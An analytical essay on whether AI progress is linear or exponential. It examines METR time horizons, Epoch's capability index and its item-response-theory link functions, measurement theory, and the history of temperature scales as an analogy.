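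If newcomers were slower by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would not change. But they may be slower by a larger factor on short tasks, where getting oriented is much of the work. Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems whose task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Using these estimates, the horizon doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

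METR then timed its contractors on six of the problems:

| Estimated length | Problems timed | Engineer familiar with the code (estimate) | Contractors (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 4 | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The longer problems take 31 times as long as the shorter ones by the estimates, a difference of 4.9 doublings, but 4 times as long by the contractors' times, a difference of 2 doublings. A model whose horizon moved from the first row to the second in a year would have a doubling time of 2.4 months by the estimates and 6 months by the contractors' times. Six problems are far too few to establish how to convert between the two measures, but they suggest that "human time" is several different scales that all use minutes as the unit.

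The exponential shape of the trend depends less on whose task times are used than the doubling time does. Suppose one group's times are a power of another's, t′ = c × tᵖ. Then log t′ = log c + p × log t, so a trend that is straight on a logarithmic axis stays straight, with p times the slope. Growth is exponential in both groups' times, but switching from t to t′ divides the doubling time by p. If the two groups' times were related in some other way, the shape would change too.

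A change to a task can even increase the time humans need while making the task easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the instructions vaguer. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, although the file was called "ARA report". This is a single task, but it shows how human time can increase for reasons unrelated to what makes a task hard for a model.

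### Whether capability doubles with the horizon

Lewis's main argument against treating minutes as a direct measure of capability is based on the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, a larger gain than all earlier progress combined. If capability were linear in minutes, this one version update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and concludes that capability must be some other, unknown function of the horizon.

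He concedes that the example is favourable. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, estimates at that end of the scale are very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. But better data wouldn't remove the problem. Whenever a quantity more than doubles in one step, that step is larger than everything before it, and a long exponential will contain many such steps.

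Whether that is absurd depends on what kind of quantity capability is. When an economy doubles in size, the latest doubling adds as much output as the economy had before it, and no one objects. The consequence seems odd only if capability is more like skill than output. Lewis also considers the possibility that intuitions about ability are compressed, as hearing compresses loudness, in which case task times in minutes could be right and the intuitions misleading. As I read it, the argument doesn't refute the claim that capability doubles, but anyone who makes the claim has to accept that Opus 4.6 added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. Many people who speak of exponential capability would probably be reluctant to accept that.

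A more promising defence of measuring capability in minutes is that employers pay for time. An AI that can do a two-hour job can replace twice as much paid work as one that can do a one-hour job, at least on that job. This defence substitutes economic usefulness for capability. Usefulness is easier to check, but the evidence so far is mixed. METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of the time horizon reports that OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though a job's price should be a decent guide to the hours it takes. The note's author says he still doesn't know why.

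METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A person working with the better model may have to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the failures are more complicated. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, Kwa says he wouldn't be surprised if a doubled horizon made people only about 1.2 times faster, on average, on tasks much longer than the horizon.

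If Kwa's guess held for every doubling, so that each one multiplied people's speed by 1.2, ten doublings would make the horizon 1,024 times as long and people 6.2 times as fast. Usefulness would be proportional to the horizon raised to the power of 0.26. It would still grow exponentially, but would double about every 26 months instead of every seven. The power is also well below 0.65, the value at which the apparent speed-up of late 2025 turned into a slowdown. Kwa offered his guess for one doubling, not as a general rule, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the conversion.

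### The argument from an infinite horizon

Some forecasters expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, for a reason that has little to do with the data. Kwa and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite horizon if it could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point have outgrown every exponential.

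The argument is valid, but it combines a fact about the scale with a prediction about progress. The fact is that the scale assigns an infinite number to a finite level of capability. Kwa and colleagues say that an infinite horizon does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI. Progress need not speed up to get there. For example, if a model's horizon in hours were the share of human tasks it can do divided by the share it can't, a steady rise in the first share from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would take the horizon from 1 hour to 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9, and at 100% it would be infinite. The prediction is that AI will reach that level, and the infinity on the scale is not evidence for it. The argument also doesn't show when the curve would start to bend, which could be years before AGI or just before it.

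AI can also keep improving without the horizon ever becoming infinite. Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where the horizon h works like a radioactive half-life. As long as any risk of a fatal mistake remains, the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon stays finite. In this model, a doubling of the horizon has a definite meaning, which is that the failure rate has halved. A horizon that doubles every seven months therefore reflects a failure rate that halves every seven months.

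The model's constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, since log 0.5 / log 0.8 = 3.1. METR's measured 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, so success falls off more gradually than the model predicts. That could be because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The test is also weakened by METR's use of a two-parameter curve, which METR acknowledges doesn't estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one.

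The choice between these accounts has a large effect on forecasts. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has a model of AI timelines with a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. In a simplified version, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months, or nT when d is exactly 1. When d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T / (1 − d) months. With a first doubling of four months, the totals are:

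| d | 4 doublings | 8 doublings | 16 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 12.7 months | 19.4 months | 24.7 months | 26.7 months |
| 0.92 | 14.2 months | 24.3 months | 36.8 months | 50 months |
| 1 (exponential) | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months | Never |
| 1.08 | 18.0 months | 42.5 months | 121 months | Never |

The first and third rows are about three months apart after four doublings and more than three years apart after sixteen, when one of them is about to reach infinity.

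The full AI Futures model contains much more than this, but it is similarly sensitive to d. According to METR, changing d alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over coding work, between 2028 and 2050. With the model's default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match a faster scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034. METR considers the infinite-horizon argument a good one but notes there is little data on how far growth will depart from an exponential. A forecaster who sets d below 1 because AGI would have an infinite horizon gets the direction of the departure from the definition of the scale, but needs another source for its size, which determines the date.

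### A horizon relative to human reliability

METR's choice of a fixed success rate is a convention. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a horizon could instead be the task length up to which a model is more reliable than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines this human-relative horizon as the length at which the model's success curve crosses that of METR's human participants. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, but it is more reliable than the participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Over the same period, the human-relative horizon doubles every 1.9 months and the 50% horizon every 6.8 months.

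The author also compared an exponential with a hyperbola, using a standard statistical method that penalises extra parameters. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon but only 45% for the 50% horizon. The author cautions that these results are sensitive to which models are included.

The formula for the crossing explains much of the difference. Let x be the logarithm (base 2) of task length in minutes. If the log-odds of success are a − bx for the AI and A − Bx for people, the two curves cross at

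x = (a − A) / (b − B)

As the AI's slope b approaches the human slope B, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing grows without bound. The table below compares an invented model, with a = 4 and a slope that improves by the same amount every year, with people for whom A = 2 and B = 0.3.

| Year | AI's slope | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes |
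| 2 | 0.7 | 52 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.3 hours | 17 hours |
| 5 | 0.4 | 17 hours | 17,476 hours |
| 6 | 0.3 | 172 hours | Infinite |

Both columns describe the same successes and failures. In year 6 the model still fails half of all month-long tasks, but its human-relative horizon is infinite because people fail even more of them.

The quality of the human results is therefore decisive. METR's participants had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extrapolates the participants' curve to a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks. It projects that AI will overtake the participants at every task length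 by 2 September 2026, or by April 2027 if people's true success rate on 16-hour tasks is 80% rather than the measured 22%.

The post also notes that Opus 4.5 has "effectively caught up with the human slope", at least by METR's weak human baseline. If so, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already had a human-relative horizon close to infinite, although METR put its 50% horizon at about five hours.

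## Judging scales built from many benchmark scores

METR can compute a time horizon only for tasks whose human working time it knows or can estimate. Most benchmarks lack these timings and report only the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Epoch AI combines these percentages into the ECI. How much we can infer about AI progress from the ECI's nearly straight line depends on how Epoch combines them.

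### Why a percentage turns steady progress into an S-curve

A percentage score can stay near 0% for years while models improve, because the tasks are still too hard for them, and it flattens again near 100%. Steady progress therefore appears as an S-curve.

The steepness of the S-curve depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles of equal estimated difficulty. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The table below is based on Epoch's estimates for the two benchmarks and an assumed gain of 14 ECI points a year for the best model, roughly the recent rate.

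| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI of the best model | 117.4 | 131.4 | 145.4 | 159.4 | 173.4 |
| Expected score on WeirdML | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI | 0.3% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

Judged by ARC-AGI alone, AI models would seem to make a breakthrough in years 3 and 4 and stagnate in year 5. On WeirdML, the same models seem to improve at a fairly even pace. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the difference to how much the questions vary in difficulty. According to the post, a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability. A test with questions of varied difficulty covers a wider range, but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

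### The equation behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch uses to join many such S-curves together. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b, which psychometricians call discrimination, sets how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. The link function σ, the same logistic function as in METR's fit, converts the product of the slope and the gap, which can be any number, into a score between 0% and 100%.

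C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. From these they estimated 253 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less two fixed by convention), so they had about five scores per estimated number. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method can compare two benchmarks only through models tested on both.

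The equation comes from item response theory, the statistical framework behind many school and psychological tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, list linking two tests among the theory's uses. Psychologists usually work with each person's answer to each question, whereas Ho and colleagues use each model's average over a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no more detailed published results. One drawback, they note, is that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, although the questions would be the same. The current index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, keeps the same equation but uses a Bayesian fit that gives each model a range of plausible values.

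Benchmark scores can't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves every gap C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Halving every C and D while doubling every slope α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because α(C − D) stays the same. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI uses a different zero and unit, so GPT-5 scores 150 on it.

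Moving the zero point or changing the size of the unit does not affect the ratio between two gaps. O1-mini is 0.56 units above GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 above it, so o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 whatever zero point and unit are used. An interval scale permits these two changes and no others, so the ECI would be an interval scale if its link function had the right shape.

### How the link function sets the size of the gaps

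We convert a score p back to a capability by solving the equation for C. With the logistic link, α(C − D) equals ln(p / (1 − p)). Other links give different values for the same score. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, a 2025 paper on survey and test data, uses the cumulative normal curve, which looks much like the logistic. A cruder choice is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

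On OTIS Mock AIME, a benchmark in the style of a mathematics competition, o1 scored 73%, o3 84% and GPT-5 91%, in data from Epoch AI. (The o1 score is for medium reasoning effort and the other two are for high.) OpenAI released o3 120 days after o1, and GPT-5 113 days after o3. The three links turn these scores into the following gaps:

| Link function | Gap from o1 to o3 | Gap from o3 to GPT-5 | Change in speed |
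|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.11 | 0.07 | −32% |
| Normal curve | 0.38 | 0.35 | −4% |
| Logistic curve | 0.66 | 0.66 | +5% |

Each row has its own unit, so the two gaps can be compared only within a row. The disagreement between the normal and logistic curves means little, since rounding the scores to whole percentages could produce it. The straight line shows a clear slowdown because it assumes a percentage point is no harder to gain near the top than in the middle.

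Using many benchmarks reduces this problem because a model that scores 91% on one test will often score near 50% on a harder one, where the three curves differ less. But the fit then has to connect the two tests, and a lopsided link can distort the whole scale at that step.

In a hypothetical series of benchmarks, each is harder than the one before. Every year, the best score on the current benchmark rises from 10% to 80%. A model that scores 80% on that benchmark scores 10% on the next, while a slightly better model scores 90% and 20%. The capability gap between these two models therefore corresponds to both the step from 80% to 90% on the old benchmark and the step from 10% to 20% on the new one.

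On a symmetric curve such as the logistic, the step from 10% to 20% is as large as the step from 80% to 90%. The new benchmark then has the same slope as the old one, and climbing it represents the same gain in capability. But if scores actually follow a curve that leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly, such as 1 − exp(−e^x), the first step is 2.1 times as large as the second. The new benchmark must then be 2.1 times as steep, so climbing it takes less than half as much capability. With the mirror image of this curve, climbing it takes 2.1 times as much.

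| Link function | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any symmetric curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Linear |
| Slow start, fast finish | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.11 | Levels off |
| Fast start, slow finish | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.2 | Exponential |

All of these links reproduce the invented scores perfectly. If more models had taken both tests, some links might fit better than others, so the intervals are not purely a matter of convention. But such a comparison works only if every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched, which is doubtful for real benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep scores below 100%.

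In an appendix, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with the straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fit the data about equally well (R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve) and was similarly good at predicting scores left out of the fit, so we can't tell from their 1,324 scores which curve is right. But the appendix compares only the quality of the fit. It doesn't show how the choice of curve changes the gaps between models, which determine whether progress appears to have sped up. Both curves are also symmetric, so the check doesn't cover asymmetric curves, which would distort the scale most.

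Ho and colleagues note that capability rose linearly over time, although their fit used no dates. This is a real finding, but their choice of link makes it less surprising. They chose an S-shaped link partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve over time. If a score follows a logistic curve over time, undoing a logistic link leaves a straight line. The dates therefore had some influence through the choice of link, but they did not guarantee the result, because the steps between benchmarks could still have made the trend nonlinear.

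### Whether ten points are always worth the same

Epoch AI claims that a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. It also claims that changes in the trend's slope, such as the steepening in 2024, indicate faster or slower progress, even though the slope itself is an arbitrary number. The second claim follows if the scale's intervals are equal, but their equality comes from the statistical model used to build the scale.

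Researchers who use item response theory on people usually make the same assumption. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory*, a 2015 paper on a physics test, describes how the theory turns a bounded score into an unbounded ability that is "assumed to be an interval scale". *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) instead presents a model in which ability has a floor, where the chance of success is zero on every question, and a ceiling, where it is 100%. In one of its examples, an examinee answers 60% of the questions correctly but is only 39% of the way up the ability scale. Epoch points out that the ECI has no maximum. This too follows from the link function, since a logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinity.

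One way to test a scale's intervals is to ask whether people find equal gaps equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues added older data, they got scores of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The second jump is about 1.6 times as large as the first, yet they acknowledge that many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Either could be true, but the claim that equal gaps are equally impressive still fails on the most familiar example, and using the releases in between to explain the failure makes the claim hard to test.

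A commenter on Epoch's LessWrong post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the ECI uses more data and more varied data. More data reduces noise, and more variety makes the index less dependent on coding. But neither corrects a link function with the wrong shape, because every score passes through it. Because Ho and colleagues published their code, anyone who claims that progress changed speed can repeat the fit with several link functions, including asymmetric ones, and report whether the change remains.

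### One series that is both linear and exponential

Ho and colleagues also translated their capability scores into time horizons. They took the models that METR had tested, used a random 60% of them to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the other 40%. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. This is closer than most single benchmarks come. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

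The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Starting from GPT-4's 1.60, the formula gives:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.70 | 3.25 |
| Time horizon | 3.8 minutes | 29 minutes | 3.6 hours | 28 hours |

Capability rises by the same amount every year, while the horizon is multiplied by 7.6. The horizon doubles whenever capability rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, which takes 4.1 months at this speed. (Ho and colleagues give about 5 months in their main text and about 4 in a footnote.)

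It would be natural to conclude that capability is really linear and that minutes merely stretch it. But the ECI's equation works just as well in minutes. Let h_m be the horizon that the formula gives for the model, and h_b the horizon of a model that scores 50% on the benchmark. Substituting the formula into the equation gives

score = 1 / (1 + (h_b / h_m)^(α_b / 3.69))

This version predicts exactly the same scores as before, but they depend on the ratio between two horizons instead of the difference between two capabilities. An analyst who started with it would find exponential growth in the same 1,324 scores, with an equally good fit. The benchmark data therefore cannot show whether capability grows by equal amounts or by equal factors.

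### What an interval means in Elo and Rasch scales

Some scales do give their intervals a definite meaning. In the Elo system, which chess players use, the expected result depends on the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are the ratings and draws are ignored. A lead of 100 points means winning odds of about 1.8 to 1, a lead of 200 means 3.2 to 1, and a lead of 400 means 10 to 1. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, whoever the opponent is.

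The Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, treats a test question as an opponent that a person beats by answering correctly. Its equation is the ECI's with the same slope for every question. Each extra unit of ability multiplies a person's odds of answering correctly by e (about 2.7), whatever the question's difficulty, so equal intervals on this scale are equal changes in log-odds.

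The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. With Epoch's estimates, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch could build a Rasch version from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but it would have to discard many others.

Even a Rasch scale can be read in two ways. In log-odds, it is an interval scale. Undoing the logarithm gives a strength on a ratio scale, such as 10^(S/400) in chess, where S is the Elo rating. A player with twice the strength has twice the odds against any opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. If a model's Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, its strength grows exponentially. Both scales describe the chance of winning or answering correctly, which may be close to what people mean by ability in chess. But a pupil who gets 80% on a mathematics test has four times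 the odds of one who gets 50%, and few teachers would call the first pupil four times as good at mathematics.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, base their scale on people's success rates instead. They define the level of a task as −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could do it and B is a base that they estimate for each kind of ability. With a base of 10, one person in 10 can do a level 1 task, one in 100 a level 2 task and one in 1,000 a level 3 task. One weakness of the method is that it relies on large language models to extrapolate from the people who took a test to the whole world. Romero and colleagues regard the levels as a ratio scale, and level 0 does have a clear meaning, since everyone succeeds there. But even with a human reference population, whether progress looks exponential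 depends on the choice of unit. If a model climbs one level a year on the base-10 scale, its progress is linear in levels, while the share of people who could match it falls to a tenth of its previous value each year.

### Testing whether ability is a quantity

In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that order alone can establish intervals, without assuming a curve, if the order follows certain patterns. Their theory of additive conjoint measurement covers results that depend on two things, such as a model's ability and a benchmark's easiness. If the results satisfy the theory's axioms, each model can be given a number for ability and each benchmark a number for easiness, so that the sums put all the results in the right order. Those numbers form interval scales.

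The axioms begin with a consistent ordering of all the results. The models must also rank the same way on every benchmark, and the benchmarks the same way for every model. Two technical axioms require that a change in ability can always be offset by a change in easiness, and that no gap is infinitely larger than another. The most revealing axiom is double cancellation, which is easiest to see in a table. These success rates are invented:

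| | Hard benchmark | Medium benchmark | Easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Model C | 45% | 65% | 80% |

The models rank the same way in every column and the benchmarks the same way in every row, so nothing looks wrong. Now suppose that each result reflects ability plus easiness. B does better on the hard benchmark (25%) than A does on the medium one (20%), so

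B + hard > A + medium

C does better on the medium benchmark (65%) than B does on the easy one (60%), so

C + medium > B + easy

Adding the two lines and cancelling B and "medium", which appear on both sides, leaves

C + hard > A + easy

C should therefore do better on the hard benchmark than A does on the easy one, but C gets 45% and A gets 50%. No ability and easiness values can produce this table with any link function that all the benchmarks share. If C had scored 55% on the hard benchmark, there would be no contradiction.

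The ECI fails an earlier axiom because which of two benchmarks is easier can depend on the model. Epoch AI expects a model with an ECI of 140 to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 to score 59% and 72%, so WeirdML is the easier benchmark only for the weaker model. Any two benchmarks with different slopes switch order like this at some ECI value, so the ECI cannot get its intervals from a simple sum of ability and easiness. The ranking of models also varies between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

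Michell has long criticised his fellow psychologists for skipping tests of this kind. He thinks it is an empirical question whether an ability is a quantity, with gaps that can be added and compared, and that most of the field simply assumes it is. He does not think a well-fitting Rasch model settles the question. If people always answered questions below their ability correctly and failed all the others, their answers would reveal only an order. The intervals in the Rasch model therefore come entirely from the randomness in people's answers, and it is odd that removing error would destroy the measurement.

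Applied to AI benchmarks, Michell's argument implies that if models solved every task below their capability and none above it, a benchmark's curve would show only how its designer had spread the tasks over levels of difficulty. Ho and colleagues likewise interpret the curve's slope as the spread of a benchmark's tasks. Under this interpretation, assuming the same link for all benchmarks means assuming that dozens of independent teams spread their tasks in the same bell-shaped pattern.

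Mokken scaling does not assume a particular curve relating ability to the chance of success on a question. It requires only that this chance never falls as ability rises and, in a stricter version, that the curves for different questions do not cross. Researchers can check both conditions against the data. However, the method only ranks test-takers, so a Mokken scale of AI models could not show whether progress sped up.

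### How the choice of scale changed findings about schoolchildren

Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test, and the designers of traditional IQ tests set the intervals between scores even more directly. They rank people by raw score and assign IQs so that they form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Going from 85 to 100 means overtaking about 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%, but both count as 15 points because the designers chose a bell curve.

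The choice of scale matters more when researchers study growth. Seltzer, Frank and Bryk (1994), in *The Metric Matters*, examined how it affects conclusions about pupils' progress. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, did the same for a well-known finding in the United States, that the gap in reading scores between black and white children widens in the first years of school.

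The choice of scale can determine whether a gap appears to grow or shrink. Suppose two groups average 20 and 30 points when they start school, and 60 and 75 points three years later. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, but on a logarithmic scale it has shrunk, because the ratio of the higher average to the lower has fallen from 1.5 to 1.25.

Bond and Lang took reading scores from two large surveys and rescaled them in different ways that kept the children in the same order. Plausible changes of scale reversed the growth of the gap between Black and white children in one survey, and greatly reduced it in the early school years in the other. They concluded that all of the growth up to the end of first grade, and part of the growth from first to third grade, probably reflected scaling decisions. In a later paper, they note that if order is the only restriction, the same scores are compatible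 both with a small gap that declines and with a gap that starts at zero and grows.

In that later paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang tried to avoid the problem by tying the scores to an outcome outside the test. They replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score in that grade eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large from the beginning and stayed roughly constant. Education has a natural unit, years, that test designers don't control. But an extra year of education need not correspond to the same improvement in reading at every level, so the new scale is a more direct measure of pupils' predicted education than of their reading.

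## Looking for a unit outside the benchmarks

Bond and Lang looked outside the reading test for a unit. Physicists once had to do the same for temperature. They started with little more than judgments that one thing was hotter than another and ended with a ratio scale, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in his book *Inventing Temperature*.

A liquid thermometer shows a length. To convert the length into a temperature, its maker has to assume how the liquid expands as it warms. The obvious check is to compare the expansion with the true temperature, but that requires a thermometer that already works. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives readings for three liquids whose scales agree at the freezing and boiling points of water:

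| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If an object takes an hour to pass from each row to the next, it warms steadily on the mercury scale but faster every hour on the water scale, by 5, 21, 31 and then 43 degrees. The ECI and the time horizon differ in the same way.

### How physicists broke the circle

Thermometry began with fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. According to the NYU notes, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that workmen marked their thermometers by private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Finding a fixed point requires only an instrument that returns to the same mark, not one with equal intervals, but it was still hard. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the best thermometers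 of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be more reliable than boiling water.

De Luc also tried to test thermometers between the fixed points. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature should be. On his scale water boiled at 80, so equal parts of freezing and boiling water should give 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. The chemist John Dalton thought the mixtures were really warmer than De Luc had calculated, while the mineralogist René-Just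 Haüy's theory implied they were cooler. Nobody could check either view without a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test, which was whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This was a good reason to prefer air, but it didn't show that air expands evenly, because all air thermometers could share the same distortion. In 1848 the physicist William Thomson, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, still called the accepted scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

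Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a way out in the theory of steam engines. Sadi Carnot had argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold ends, whether it runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore defined a degree by work: a unit of heat descending one degree should yield the same work anywhere on the scale. A few years later he switched to a different definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Saslow (2020), in *A History of Thermodynamics*, points out that the first scale is, in effect, the logarithm of the second. If both are set to 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, an object that warms steadily on the later scale slows down on the earlier one:

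| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later scale | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Earlier, logarithmic scale | 0 | 53.9 | 100 | 140.3 | 176.1 |

Both scales are independent of any particular substance, and Saslow notes that Carnot's theory permits infinitely many others. In 1854, Rudolf Clausius supplied the missing condition for choosing among them. He divided each amount of heat entering or leaving a reversible engine by the temperature at which it was transferred, and showed that on the later scale these ratios sum to zero over a full cycle. This result led him to entropy. The same law takes a much more awkward form on the logarithmic scale.

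The new scale still referred to a perfect engine, which nobody can build. Thomson and James Joule connected it to real instruments by measuring how much gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, since an ideal gas would not cool at all. The corrections came to less than half a degree between 0 and 300°C. In 1887, according to the NYU notes, Callendar and Le Chatelier used uncorrected air temperatures to estimate the correction, reasoning that the error was small. They could then use the corrected thermometer to estimate the correction again. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, and it works only if the corrections keep shrinking.

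### Whether capability could get a scale the same way

The history shows that a quantity can acquire a unit long after people start measuring it badly. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that the same iteration underlies tests of people's sense of smell, so the method isn't confined to physics. AI researchers have some advantages over researchers who test people. They can copy a model, reset it, run it thousands of times or disable parts of it, and fatigue doesn't affect the results.

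Researchers could also repeat Regnault's test now by dividing the ECI's benchmarks into two sets, building an index from each, and checking whether the two indices space the models in the same way. If the spacings differed, the ECI would have failed a minimum requirement. The spacing could still be wrong even if the two indices agreed, because both would use the same link function, just as all of Regnault's air thermometers used air.

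The reasons for doubt seem stronger to me. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference abstract, argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life cannot. Capability looks more like quality of life, since people can reasonably disagree about how much coding should count relative to vision. AI also lacks independent fixed points. Designers choose benchmark tasks that separate the current models, so the reference points change with the models they are supposed to measure.

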